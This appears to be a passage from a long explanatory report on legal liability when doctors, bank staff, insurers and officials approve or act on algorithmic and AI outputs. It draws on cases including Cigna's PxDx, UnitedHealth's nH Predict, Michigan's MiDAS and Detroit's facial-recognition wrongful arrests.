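Radiology researcher Grayson Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists now have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. If they overrule it and are wrong, the patient's lawyers will use the disagreement against them. If they act on a false alarm, the patient goes through the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

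An invented example shows how this could make care worse. Suppose that accepting the software's advice would harm 4 patients in 100 and overruling it would harm 3. Every harmed patient sues, and juries find against 50% of doctors who accepted the advice and 73% of those who overruled it, roughly as in the brain-bleed experiment. Accepting the advice then leads to 2 lost cases per 100 patients and overruling it to about 2.2, so the doctor reduces her legal risk by accepting the advice, even though that harms more patients.

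The incentive disappears if her own judgement is good enough. If overruling the software would harm only 2 patients in 100, she would lose about 1.5 cases and would be legally safer following her own opinion. At these rates, overruling is legally safer for her only if it prevents nearly a third of the harm. Tobia and colleagues make the general point that a doctor's legal risk depends on both the chance that the patient is harmed and the chance of losing the case afterwards. Their experiment measured only the chance of losing.

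The radiology results suggest that doctors have more reason to act on the software's flags than to rely on its all-clears. Participants judged a radiologist who ignored a correct flag more harshly than one who had no AI, but agreeing with a mistaken all-clear gave a radiologist no significant protection. Liability of this kind would probably lead to extra scans and treatment more often than to missed disease.

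Some doctors fear being sued for not following AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one feared that patients would sue over tests that ChatGPT had suggested and the doctor had not ordered. Another expected lawyers to use AI output against doctors, which would encourage defensive medicine. But a psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

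Deferring to the software does harm when the doctor was right and the software is wrong, but not when the software corrects the doctor's mistake. In the knee-scan experiment, some clinicians switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, even though they faced no risk of a lawsuit. In a hospital, the fear of having to explain a disagreement with the AI to a jury would add to this automation bias.

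### From mock jurors to real courts

Unlike jurors in a real trial, participants in these experiments read only a short description, heard no competing experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues used a single cancer scenario, and the results might differ for an emergency or a minor illness. All the participants knew that the patient had been harmed, which can make the rejected option look better than it did at the time. Their answers are also at least two years old, and the software and the public's experience of it have changed since.

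Actual verdicts would be better evidence, but there are still too few to establish whether a doctor is legally safer following AI or overruling it. Price and colleagues found little case law on medical AI in 2019, and Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still not enough real negligence cases to study. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that go to court can take years.

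In the meantime, the experiments may influence the outcome of real disputes. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, told Penn State that hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to settle a case. An insurer that expects jurors to punish a radiologist for overruling a correct AI flag will offer the patient more money. It may also advise the other radiologists it covers to be careful about overruling AI flags, so doctors could face consequences for doing so before any court imposes them.

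Doctors are divided about who should be responsible for an AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU, who generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs.

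### The hospital's share

The hospital often decides how the doctor uses the software. It may set how much time she has for each patient and whether she sees the AI's result before or after reading the scan. In the double-reading experiment, changing that order shifted the share of participants who sided with the patient by almost 22 percentage points. A radiologist could therefore lose a case partly because of a procedure she did not design.

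An American hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness, and those employees usually include its nurses. Many of its doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable for them if it presented them as its own staff and the patient reasonably relied on that. If jurors come to regard following the software as reasonable, patients will find both kinds of claim harder to win, because both require that someone was careless. A patient could instead sue the hospital for its own fault, or sue the developer. The developer may respond that, under the learned intermediary rule, it only had to warn the doctor.

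A hospital can itself be at fault for choosing its staff or equipment carelessly. American hospitals have a duty to check a doctor's competence before letting her practise there, and periodically afterwards. A patient could argue that hospitals should also look into an AI system's past errors and keep testing it after they buy it. Courts might resist treating software like a job applicant, but they might be more receptive to a claim that the hospital failed to evaluate a product.

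*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, shows how uncertain that claim would be. The appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product that the treating doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants' safety, but noted that such a duty could be wasteful if hospitals only repeated the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That objection is weaker for medical AI, because the FDA never reviews some of these systems before hospitals use them. However, many hospitals lack the expertise to test a complex system.

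According to Medical Economics, a hospital's duties include testing the software, training staff, arranging patients' consent and auditing the results. A developer's contractual agreement to cover the hospital's losses may not protect an independent doctor, who might have to rely on her own insurance.

### What licensing authorities expect

Gerke argues in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that guidance from professional associations is especially important while AI is not yet part of the standard of care, because the associations can help shape that standard.

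In October 2025, Utah's licensing division and its AI office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose software renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division will not discipline a doctor for relying on the software if her only role is to be the named prescriber and she has no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider. The state thus openly treats her review as nominal.

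The agreement protects her licence, but it preserves every legal remedy available to an injured patient, who could still try to sue the named doctor as well as Doctronic. The company must also cover any losses that the two state agencies suffer because of its work. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since the state has removed one penalty for the person with little control and made the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system.

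The Doctronic example does not settle what other medical boards will do. The company's application cites April 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing boards, to support cooperation between doctors, regulators and technology companies. The company also argued that routine prescription renewals are low-risk and deserve lighter regulation. Boards may be less willing to excuse a doctor who relies on software to make a new diagnosis.

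### From approving every prescription to checking a sample

Utah's pilots reduce the doctor's role in stages. The prescription renewal program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the software's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can act alone. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

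A pilot that began in autumn 2026 goes further by letting software issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's system treats adults with non-severe acne and can choose only from approved topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages, and the table's last column applies ordinary negligence rules to each.

| Stage | What the doctor does | Where a patient's claim would probably focus |
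|---|---|---|
| First stage, 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | The doctor's approval and the company's system |
| Second stage, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them | The company's system, and any delay by the doctor in correcting an error |
| Third stage | Reviews a sample every week | The company's system, and how it designed the sampling |

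In the third stage, most patients will receive a prescription that no doctor has seen. The company will struggle to blame a doctor for missing an error in a file outside her sample. Sampling therefore makes responsibility clearer than hasty approval of every case would, but it also removes a chance to stop the error before the patient uses the drug.

The early approvals are useful mainly as a small test of the software. If a doctor checks 100 prescriptions and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. After 250 clean cases, the rate could still be about 1.2%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is weaker evidence than patients' results, because a reviewer affected by automation bias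 will also agree with the system's mistakes.

Acne creams are a fairly safe way to test how well the arrangement works. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027 but may face a legal challenge before then. Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA permission before the pilot started, and whether federal law allows anyone other than a licensed human to prescribe these treatments.

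## Who answers when bank or insurance staff approve automated decisions?

Financial regulators can act without an injured claimant, whereas a patient who sues over medical AI usually has to prove that somebody was careless. Regulators generally start with the firm. A bank that lets software refuse loans or release payments is responsible for the results, as it would be if it had given the work to a clerk or an outside supplier. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' mistakes, but a regulator can also fine a bank for poor controls when no employee did anything wrong. Some regulators also want a named person to be accountable.

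### The Senior Managers regime

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016. According to the Bank of England, it is meant to increase individual accountability by making each firm give its key decision-makers clear responsibilities. The regulator's rulebook prescribes some of these, including responsibility for the firm's compliance with the rules on outsourcing. Those rules matter for AI because banks often buy software from other companies.

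A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that her part of the business complies with the regulator's requirements, but she is not automatically liable when something goes wrong there. The test resembles the standard of care in negligence, but it concerns how she controls the business, so she can fail it without having approved any particular decision. A manager in charge of lending software might have to show how she tested it, supervised the supplier and responded to early problems, even if she never saw the application that the software wrongly refused.

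### A sign-off on a supplier's letter

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, applied this test to Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. The case involved no AI, but the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains in detail why a senior manager's sign-off was inadequate.

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, was leaving the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. SABIS, the technology business of TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, was to build and run the replacement. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, where he became responsible for its relationship with SABIS.

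TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking had serious problems, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. Some problems lasted for months.

SABIS wrote to TSB on 5 April that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. In the letter, SABIS also mentioned confirmations it had received, or expected to receive, from its critical suppliers, whose statements contained caveats. Abarca then contributed a paragraph to the memo recommending that TSB go ahead. He wrote that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on its letter, but he did not explain why. The board's papers did not include the letter.

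The PRA objected that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions and expectations, when TSB needed facts about completed work. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' confirmations. SABIS also had problems with each of the smaller services it launched before the main switch, and Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to deliver the rest. The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

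The PRA set the fine at £116,600 and reduced it by 30%, to £81,620, because Abarca agreed to settle. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million, more than 230 times as much, after a similar discount. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

The PRA acknowledged that Abarca played a key part in postponing the switch from its original date in November 2017, and that he believed throughout that TSB would not go ahead until it was ready. That belief was not enough, because he had not obtained adequate evidence for it.

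A manager who approves an AI system can make the same mistake. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a company that built it on another developer's model. The supplier writes that the agent is safe and the model's developer has tested it. If the manager passes that assurance to the board without asking what the tests covered or how the agent performed in a trial, her approval adds almost nothing to the supplier's claim. She doesn't have to inspect the model herself, but she needs someone who can assess the evidence. The bank cannot avoid this duty by buying from a sister company, since the PRA applied its outsourcing rules to SABIS even though SABIS and TSB shared an owner.

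### A trader and 711 warnings

Citigroup's 2022 trading error, which also did not involve AI, shows how regulators judge a check that a more junior employee did not act on. On 2 May that year, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's British trading company, meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to The Trade's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units and created an order worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

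A pop-up window then showed the trader 711 warning messages, which would have taken nearly 24 minutes to read at two seconds each. The trader continued with the order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. Before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the amount the trader had meant to sell.

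The regulators treated the trader's mistake as only part of the explanation. They also faulted the design of the warnings, which let the trader override them, according to Better Regulation, a compliance information service. The FCA found that some of the firm's main controls were missing or deficient. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) cites failures of due skill and care, risk management, organisation and control over algorithmic trading. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

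The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, for a total of £61,646,200. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* notes that this total includes a 30% reduction for settling. Without the reduction, the fines would have been about £88 million.

In the Citigroup case, a person made the error and software carried it out, whereas a reviewer of AI is supposed to catch the software's error. But both situations depend on someone reading a warning before clicking. People who supervise coding agents approve more than nine in ten of the requests they see, and a bank that gives its staff similar prompts can expect many of them to click through. After Citigroup, such a bank will struggle to argue that displaying a warning was enough. It could instead set a firm limit that nobody can override alone, though the limit would have to be high enough to allow genuine large orders.

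### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Health insurance has produced more direct disputes about whether a person or a program made a decision. In the United States, insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and they often promise that a doctor will make that judgement. Two groups of patients claim their insurers broke this promise by leaving the decision to software.

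The first case concerns PxDx, a claims process at Cigna. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. The caseworker in the benefits example has about 240 times as long for each file.

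Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that PxDx compares treatments with preset criteria and lets doctors reject those that don't match in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening the patients' files. If that description is right, PxDx may be much simpler than a modern AI system. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the plaintiffs misunderstand how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

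Cigna's main legal defence was that a doctor was making the decisions, as it had promised. Under the insurance documents, a "Medical Director" would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the patients themselves said that doctors were using PxDx to deny claims.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the defence that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the insurance plan. He added that it would have failed even under the most deferential standard, which lets a plan administrator choose between reasonable interpretations.

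The patients brought three claims, two of them under the federal law on employee benefits. The judge let part of the case continue.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna owes the patients unpaid benefits | Dismissed for all six patients | They had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment |
| Cigna broke its duty to administer the plans faithfully | Continues for three patients | A doctor pressing a button is not a decision by a medical director |
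| Cigna competed unfairly by breaking California's law on medical reviews | Continues for two patients | The law requires a qualified person to make the decision |

The second claim could lead to an order that changes how Cigna handles insurance claims, but it is less certain to get money for a patient who paid for her own treatment. The judge confirmed that such an order was available but did not decide whether the patients could also recover money Cigna had gained.

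The ruling also shows how hard it can be to prove that software was involved. A medical officer at Cigna stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the patients had no such letter. Those three had no evidence to contradict this, so they lost their second and third claims. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016. He said he learned what it meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023, but the judge found that he had brought his unfair competition claim too late.

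The judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, so he did not decide whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. Cigna could still show that the figure is wrong or misrepresents the doctors' work. An insurer in its position could argue, for example, that doctors exercised their medical judgement when they set the criteria, and that checking a claim against those criteria is clerical work. That argument is stronger for a claim with an obviously mismatched diagnosis than for one that depends on the patient's history.

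By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in which the two sides asked for more time. They proposed that the two remaining named patients apply by 29 October for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of others whose claims went through PxDx. Cigna would respond in January 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the parties have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases.

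### California's law on medical denials

Under the Californian law in the third claim, section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed doctor or other licensed health professional may deny or modify a request for care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. That person must be competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues.

Cigna argued that its process complied because medical directors approved or denied the claims. The judge disagreed. If the patients' allegations were true, as he again assumed, the program denied the claims, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee the program. The judge's reasoning resembles the EU court's in the SCHUFA case, which treated a credit score as the real decision when lenders relied on it heavily.

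Federal law usually overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. The judge held that section 1367.01(e) fell within that exception. The section prevents Californians from buying cheaper insurance that lets someone or something other than a licensed professional decide what is medically necessary. He noted that it may also lead insurers to pay more claims, since the patients allege that PxDx saved Cigna money by denying claims it used to pay. Both effects could raise premiums, which is the main cost of requiring meaningful review.

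### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private companies insure people entitled to Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older Americans. In November 2023, some UnitedHealth customers and the estates of others who had died sued the company. The patients had asked UnitedHealth to cover care after a serious illness or injury, often in a nursing facility, and it had refused or stopped paying. Some paid for the care themselves, while others went without. The plaintiffs allege that the denials led to worse injuries and, in some cases, death.

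The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program used by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth let these estimates override the recommendations of patients' own doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow them. If that is true, the staff had little real authority to disagree. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

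The customers also allege that over 90% of the UnitedHealth denials that patients appeal are reversed. That would be strong evidence that the appealed denials were wrong, but it isn't the error rate for all denials. Suppose patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win nine. The company was wrong at least nine times, but the 990 denials nobody appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though some of them are too ill to try.

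The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) first considered whether the customers could sue without finishing their appeals. Medicare patients must normally complete a four-stage appeals process before going to court, and none of the customers had done so. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the last stage so that nobody got a final ruling to challenge. Judge John Tunheim held that, if this was true, completing the process would be futile, and he let them proceed.

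The judge then dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair practices, because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care, and a court can decide, without applying state insurance rules, whether the company kept that promise.

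The promise therefore matters more in this case than the quality of anyone's review. Medicare customers could not have brought these claims against an insurer that had told them nothing about who makes decisions, so the ruling gives insurers a reason to remove such promises from their documents. Without such a promise, a Cigna customer in California could still rely on the state's review law, but a Medicare Advantage customer probably could not, because federal law preserves state law for these plans only on licensing and insurers' solvency.

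### Evidence about the reviewers

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents about how it developed and used nH Predict, including whether it designed the program to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce what its internal AI Review Board wrote about the program and identify the board's members. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the early exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named customers' own cases.

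The order covers records dating back to November 2017 on performance reviews, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. UnitedHealth started using nH Predict in July 2019, so these records could show whether it began rewarding staff for following the program. They would be better evidence of whether staff were free to disagree than a policy stating that doctors make the final decision.

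The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing supports the customers' theory but doesn't prove it, because the company could have changed other policies in the same period. Earlier records may help distinguish between these explanations. UnitedHealth doesn't have to reveal the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, so the customers will have to make their case mainly from how people used the program.

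UnitedHealth Group's customers argue that they overpaid for insurance that did not include the human decisions they were promised. In response, the company's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the customers objected that UnitedHealth had missed the deadline for new defences by more than a year. The court allowed the defence on 1 September 2026 without ruling on whether it will succeed.

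On the same day, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the customers until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence on class certification, so the case was still some way from trial. The latest major filing listed by Georgetown Law, which tracks health litigation, is another scheduling order from 18 September.

### Have junior reviewers paid?

None of these cases has led to a public penalty against a junior employee for approving an AI output. Abarca was a senior manager, and regulators fined Citigroup itself over its trading error. The two insurance lawsuits name no individual doctor or care coordinator as a defendant.

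The patients have good reason to sue the companies, which made the promises, designed the reviews and can pay. Blaming individual reviewers could weaken the patients' argument. If they accused a Cigna doctor of making a decision carelessly, they would be accepting Cigna's claim that a doctor made it.

Junior staff still face some risk. Britain's conduct rules require most bank employees, not just senior managers, to act with due skill, care and diligence. A regulator could use those rules against someone who had the time and information to catch an error and ignored it. In the United States, a medical board could ask whether a doctor should deny claims without opening the files, whatever the courts decide about the insurer. Employers can also discipline or dismiss a reviewer privately, so the lack of public penalties doesn't show that junior staff have escaped blame.

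## Who answers when an official acts on an algorithm's advice?

The administrator in the benefits example is a private company. If a government agency ran the benefit, the woman would usually bring her claim against the agency and ask a court or tribunal to cancel the decision. She would have to show that the decision was wrong or unlawful, but not that the caseworker was careless. Winning would restore her payments but would not by itself compensate her for the hospital stay.

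Compensation can be harder to get from a government than from a company. In the United States, people generally cannot sue a state for damages in federal court unless it consents, so they sue individual officials, who can often claim immunity. Cities lack the states' protection, but they are liable for an employee's violation of constitutional rights only if the claimant shows that the city's own policy or custom caused it.

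### The duty to make the decision

Under a rule that English courts developed without computers in mind, an official who has a legal power to choose must make the choice herself. She may follow a general policy if she is willing to consider exceptions, but she can't let somebody else decide for her. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused because his policy was to reject such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

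An official who must use her own judgement may not simply defer to software, just as she may not simply defer to a colleague. A caseworker who stops every benefit that a program flags has not used her own judgement, even if the program is right about a particular claimant. She may treat its output as advice and weigh it against the file. The rule matters less where she has no choice to make, for example if the law fixes a payment by formula and the program only does the arithmetic.

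A court that finds an official approved an algorithm's advice without properly considering the case will normally send it back to the agency, which may review the file carefully and reach the same result. The claimant gets a considered decision but not necessarily any money, and the official pays nothing.

### Immunity from damages

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets Americans sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity defeats the claim unless the right was "clearly established" when the official acted. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts that would have given the official fair warning. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), repeated a common summary that immunity protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law".

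Immunity depends on how clear the law was, not on how carefully the official worked. An official who approves an algorithm's output without reading the file may be immune because no court has yet ruled that practice unlawful. A court could therefore cancel her decision because she left it to the algorithm, but still dismiss the damages claim against her.

Section 1983 also makes officials liable only for what they did themselves. A supervisor is not liable for her staff's violations just because she was in charge. When many people designed and ran a system, a claimant may struggle to connect any one of them to the part that caused the harm.

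### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a program it built with private contractors to process claims and detect fraud. MiDAS used decision trees and was far simpler than modern AI. If a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers, the software recorded a finding of fraud and sent the notice without requiring an official to judge whether the claimant had meant to deceive.

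The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 of these findings, and 93% did not involve fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Most claimants learned of the accusation only after the time for appeal had run out. The agency did not answer their calls and took money from their wages and tax refunds. It switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, almost two years after the launch.

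Claimants sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees, and in 2019 the appeals court let a claim against the employees proceed. Earlier cases had clearly established that a state must give people notice and a hearing before taking away their benefits, and the judges held that using new software to do it made no difference. An agency therefore cannot get immunity for its staff simply by automating a practice courts have already forbidden.

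The trial judge later narrowed the case, refusing to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left four people, and dismissing all but two of the agency employees. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused immunity to these two, who were supervisors, but the appeals court reversed in 2023 by two votes to one. By then the evidence showed that the software had accused the four claimants after their benefits had ended. The agency had sent them notices and allowed 30 days to object before it took any money. The majority severely criticised MiDAS as policy but found no earlier decision ruling against notices like these. It said it would have ruled the same way if staff had run the whole process by hand.

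Judge Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. To her, the supervisors appeared to be using their own incompetence as an excuse. The claimants had also argued that state and federal law required an agency representative to examine claims, a duty close to that of making the decision. The majority did not rule on that argument because the trial judge had not held the two supervisors responsible for the automatic decisions.

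Two of the contractors argued in their defence that humans as well as MiDAS had a role in deciding the claimants' cases, and that the injuries were not fairly traceable to the companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Despite this argument, the claims against both companies were still pending in June 2023. The immunity ruling covered only the supervisors' personal liability, so it did not settle what the contractors or the state might owe.

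### Detroit's mistaken face matches

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. A person then decides whether any of them shows the suspect. Police policies commonly treat the result as a lead, not proof.

*Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the most detailed account of such a review. In January 2023 a Detroit man reported a carjacking. A detective found gas station video of a woman who seemed to have helped the robber, and asked for a facial recognition search. The search used a low-quality screenshot in which a hat hid the woman's forehead and eyebrows, and the software returned 73 candidates.

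An investigator narrowed the 73 to one, Porcha Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it, but the court had no evidence of how he made it. The victim then picked Woodruff's eight-year-old photo from a lineup. The detective asked for an arrest warrant, a captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. By then, seven officials had selected Woodruff or approved a later step.

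Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the video. The detective testified that she saw the mistake immediately. The detective told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and informed the magistrate at that day's hearing, but she had no power to cancel the warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. The court dismissed the charges on 7 March.

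Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective in August 2025. A warrant normally protects the officer who requested it, unless she knowingly or recklessly made false statements or left out important facts. The detective had seen a record of a tattoo on Woodruff's arm but no tattoo on the woman in the video, and she did not mention the discrepancy. The judge thought this might have been negligent but found it neither reckless nor important enough to undermine the warrant. The detective also had no duty to keep investigating when she knew of no evidence that cleared Woodruff. The same degree of carelessness is less likely to make a police officer liable than a doctor, because a patient suing a doctor needs to prove only negligence.

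The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the lineup was no real check on the software. A false match tends to look like the suspect, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake as the software. And if the real suspect was not in the database, all 73 candidates were wrong. Judge Levy took these arguments seriously but did not rule on them, because Woodruff had declined to adopt them. She added that the detective would probably have been immune anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned the detective.

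Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides did not agree, according to Michigan Public (2025). The police opened an internal investigation into the detective, who their chief said "should have done a better job", BridgeDetroit reported.

Two Detroit men did receive settlements. Police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for 30 hours. Their only evidence was a supposed match between grainy security footage and an old driving licence photo, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Michael Oliver (who shares a surname with the detective in Woodruff's case) spent more than two days in jail after Donald Bussa, the detective in Williams's case, ran a distorted still from a phone video through face recognition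 software. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* notes that Bussa claimed immunity, but the parties settled before the judge ruled on it.

The table compares these cases with one from Kentucky.

| Person arrested | Evidence besides the match | Result for the claimant | Result for the detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | An eyewitness identification | $110,000 settlement | Claims dismissed as part of the settlement |
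| Robert Williams, 2020 | None that police produced | $300,000 settlement | No discipline |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | The victim's choice from a lineup | Lost in August 2025 | Won the lawsuit |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, 2024 (Kentucky) | None, according to the lawsuit | Case continues | No immunity at this stage |

Williams obtained policy changes as well as a payment. Under the 2024 agreement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on facial recognition results. They must also train officers and audit the cases since February 2017 in which they used the technology to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

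The police department was less clear about individual fault. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) recounts that its chief had called Bussa's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy", yet the department did not discipline him. In testimony published by the ACLU (2024), an official who had handled discipline said that internal investigators found misconduct by three other officers. They cleared one, a detective who had worked on the case earlier, of breaking the facial recognition policy but faulted him for not adding case notes. He received a written reprimand, which leaves an officer's personnel file after two years. Investigators also faulted his lieutenant for not checking that he had written the notes.

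The official had recommended lighter penalties for both because so many people could have changed the outcome that none was the sole cause. That was fair to each of them, but it meant nobody faced a serious penalty for relying on the match.

### Fair warning for the next officer

The Kentucky case may make immunity harder to claim. Osorio spent time in jail over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith let him sue the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

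Kentucky and Michigan belong to the same federal circuit, and Judge Levy noted that courts there may look to one another's decisions when deciding whether a right was clearly established. A Detroit detective who made an arrest on a match alone would now find it harder to argue that she had no warning. The ruling would help someone in Woodruff's position less, because the police in her case also had the victim's identification. It is also an early decision, and the detective may still win.

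Warning police that a facial recognition match is not proof has not worked well. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been given this warning, according to the ACLU of Maryland. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen such arrests in the United States in recent years. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in detention after an alleged match is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

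### Flags and scores in the Netherlands and Spain

Some government algorithms assess risk rather than identify suspects. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials checked files that a risk model had flagged, and the authorities wrongly treated many families as fraudsters. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger facing victims of domestic violence, and they rarely change its scores.

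These systems can make a reviewer too suspicious or not cautious enough. A fraud flag may make her suspicious before she opens the file, so that she reads an innocent mistake as dishonesty, while a low danger score may reassure her when she should be worried.

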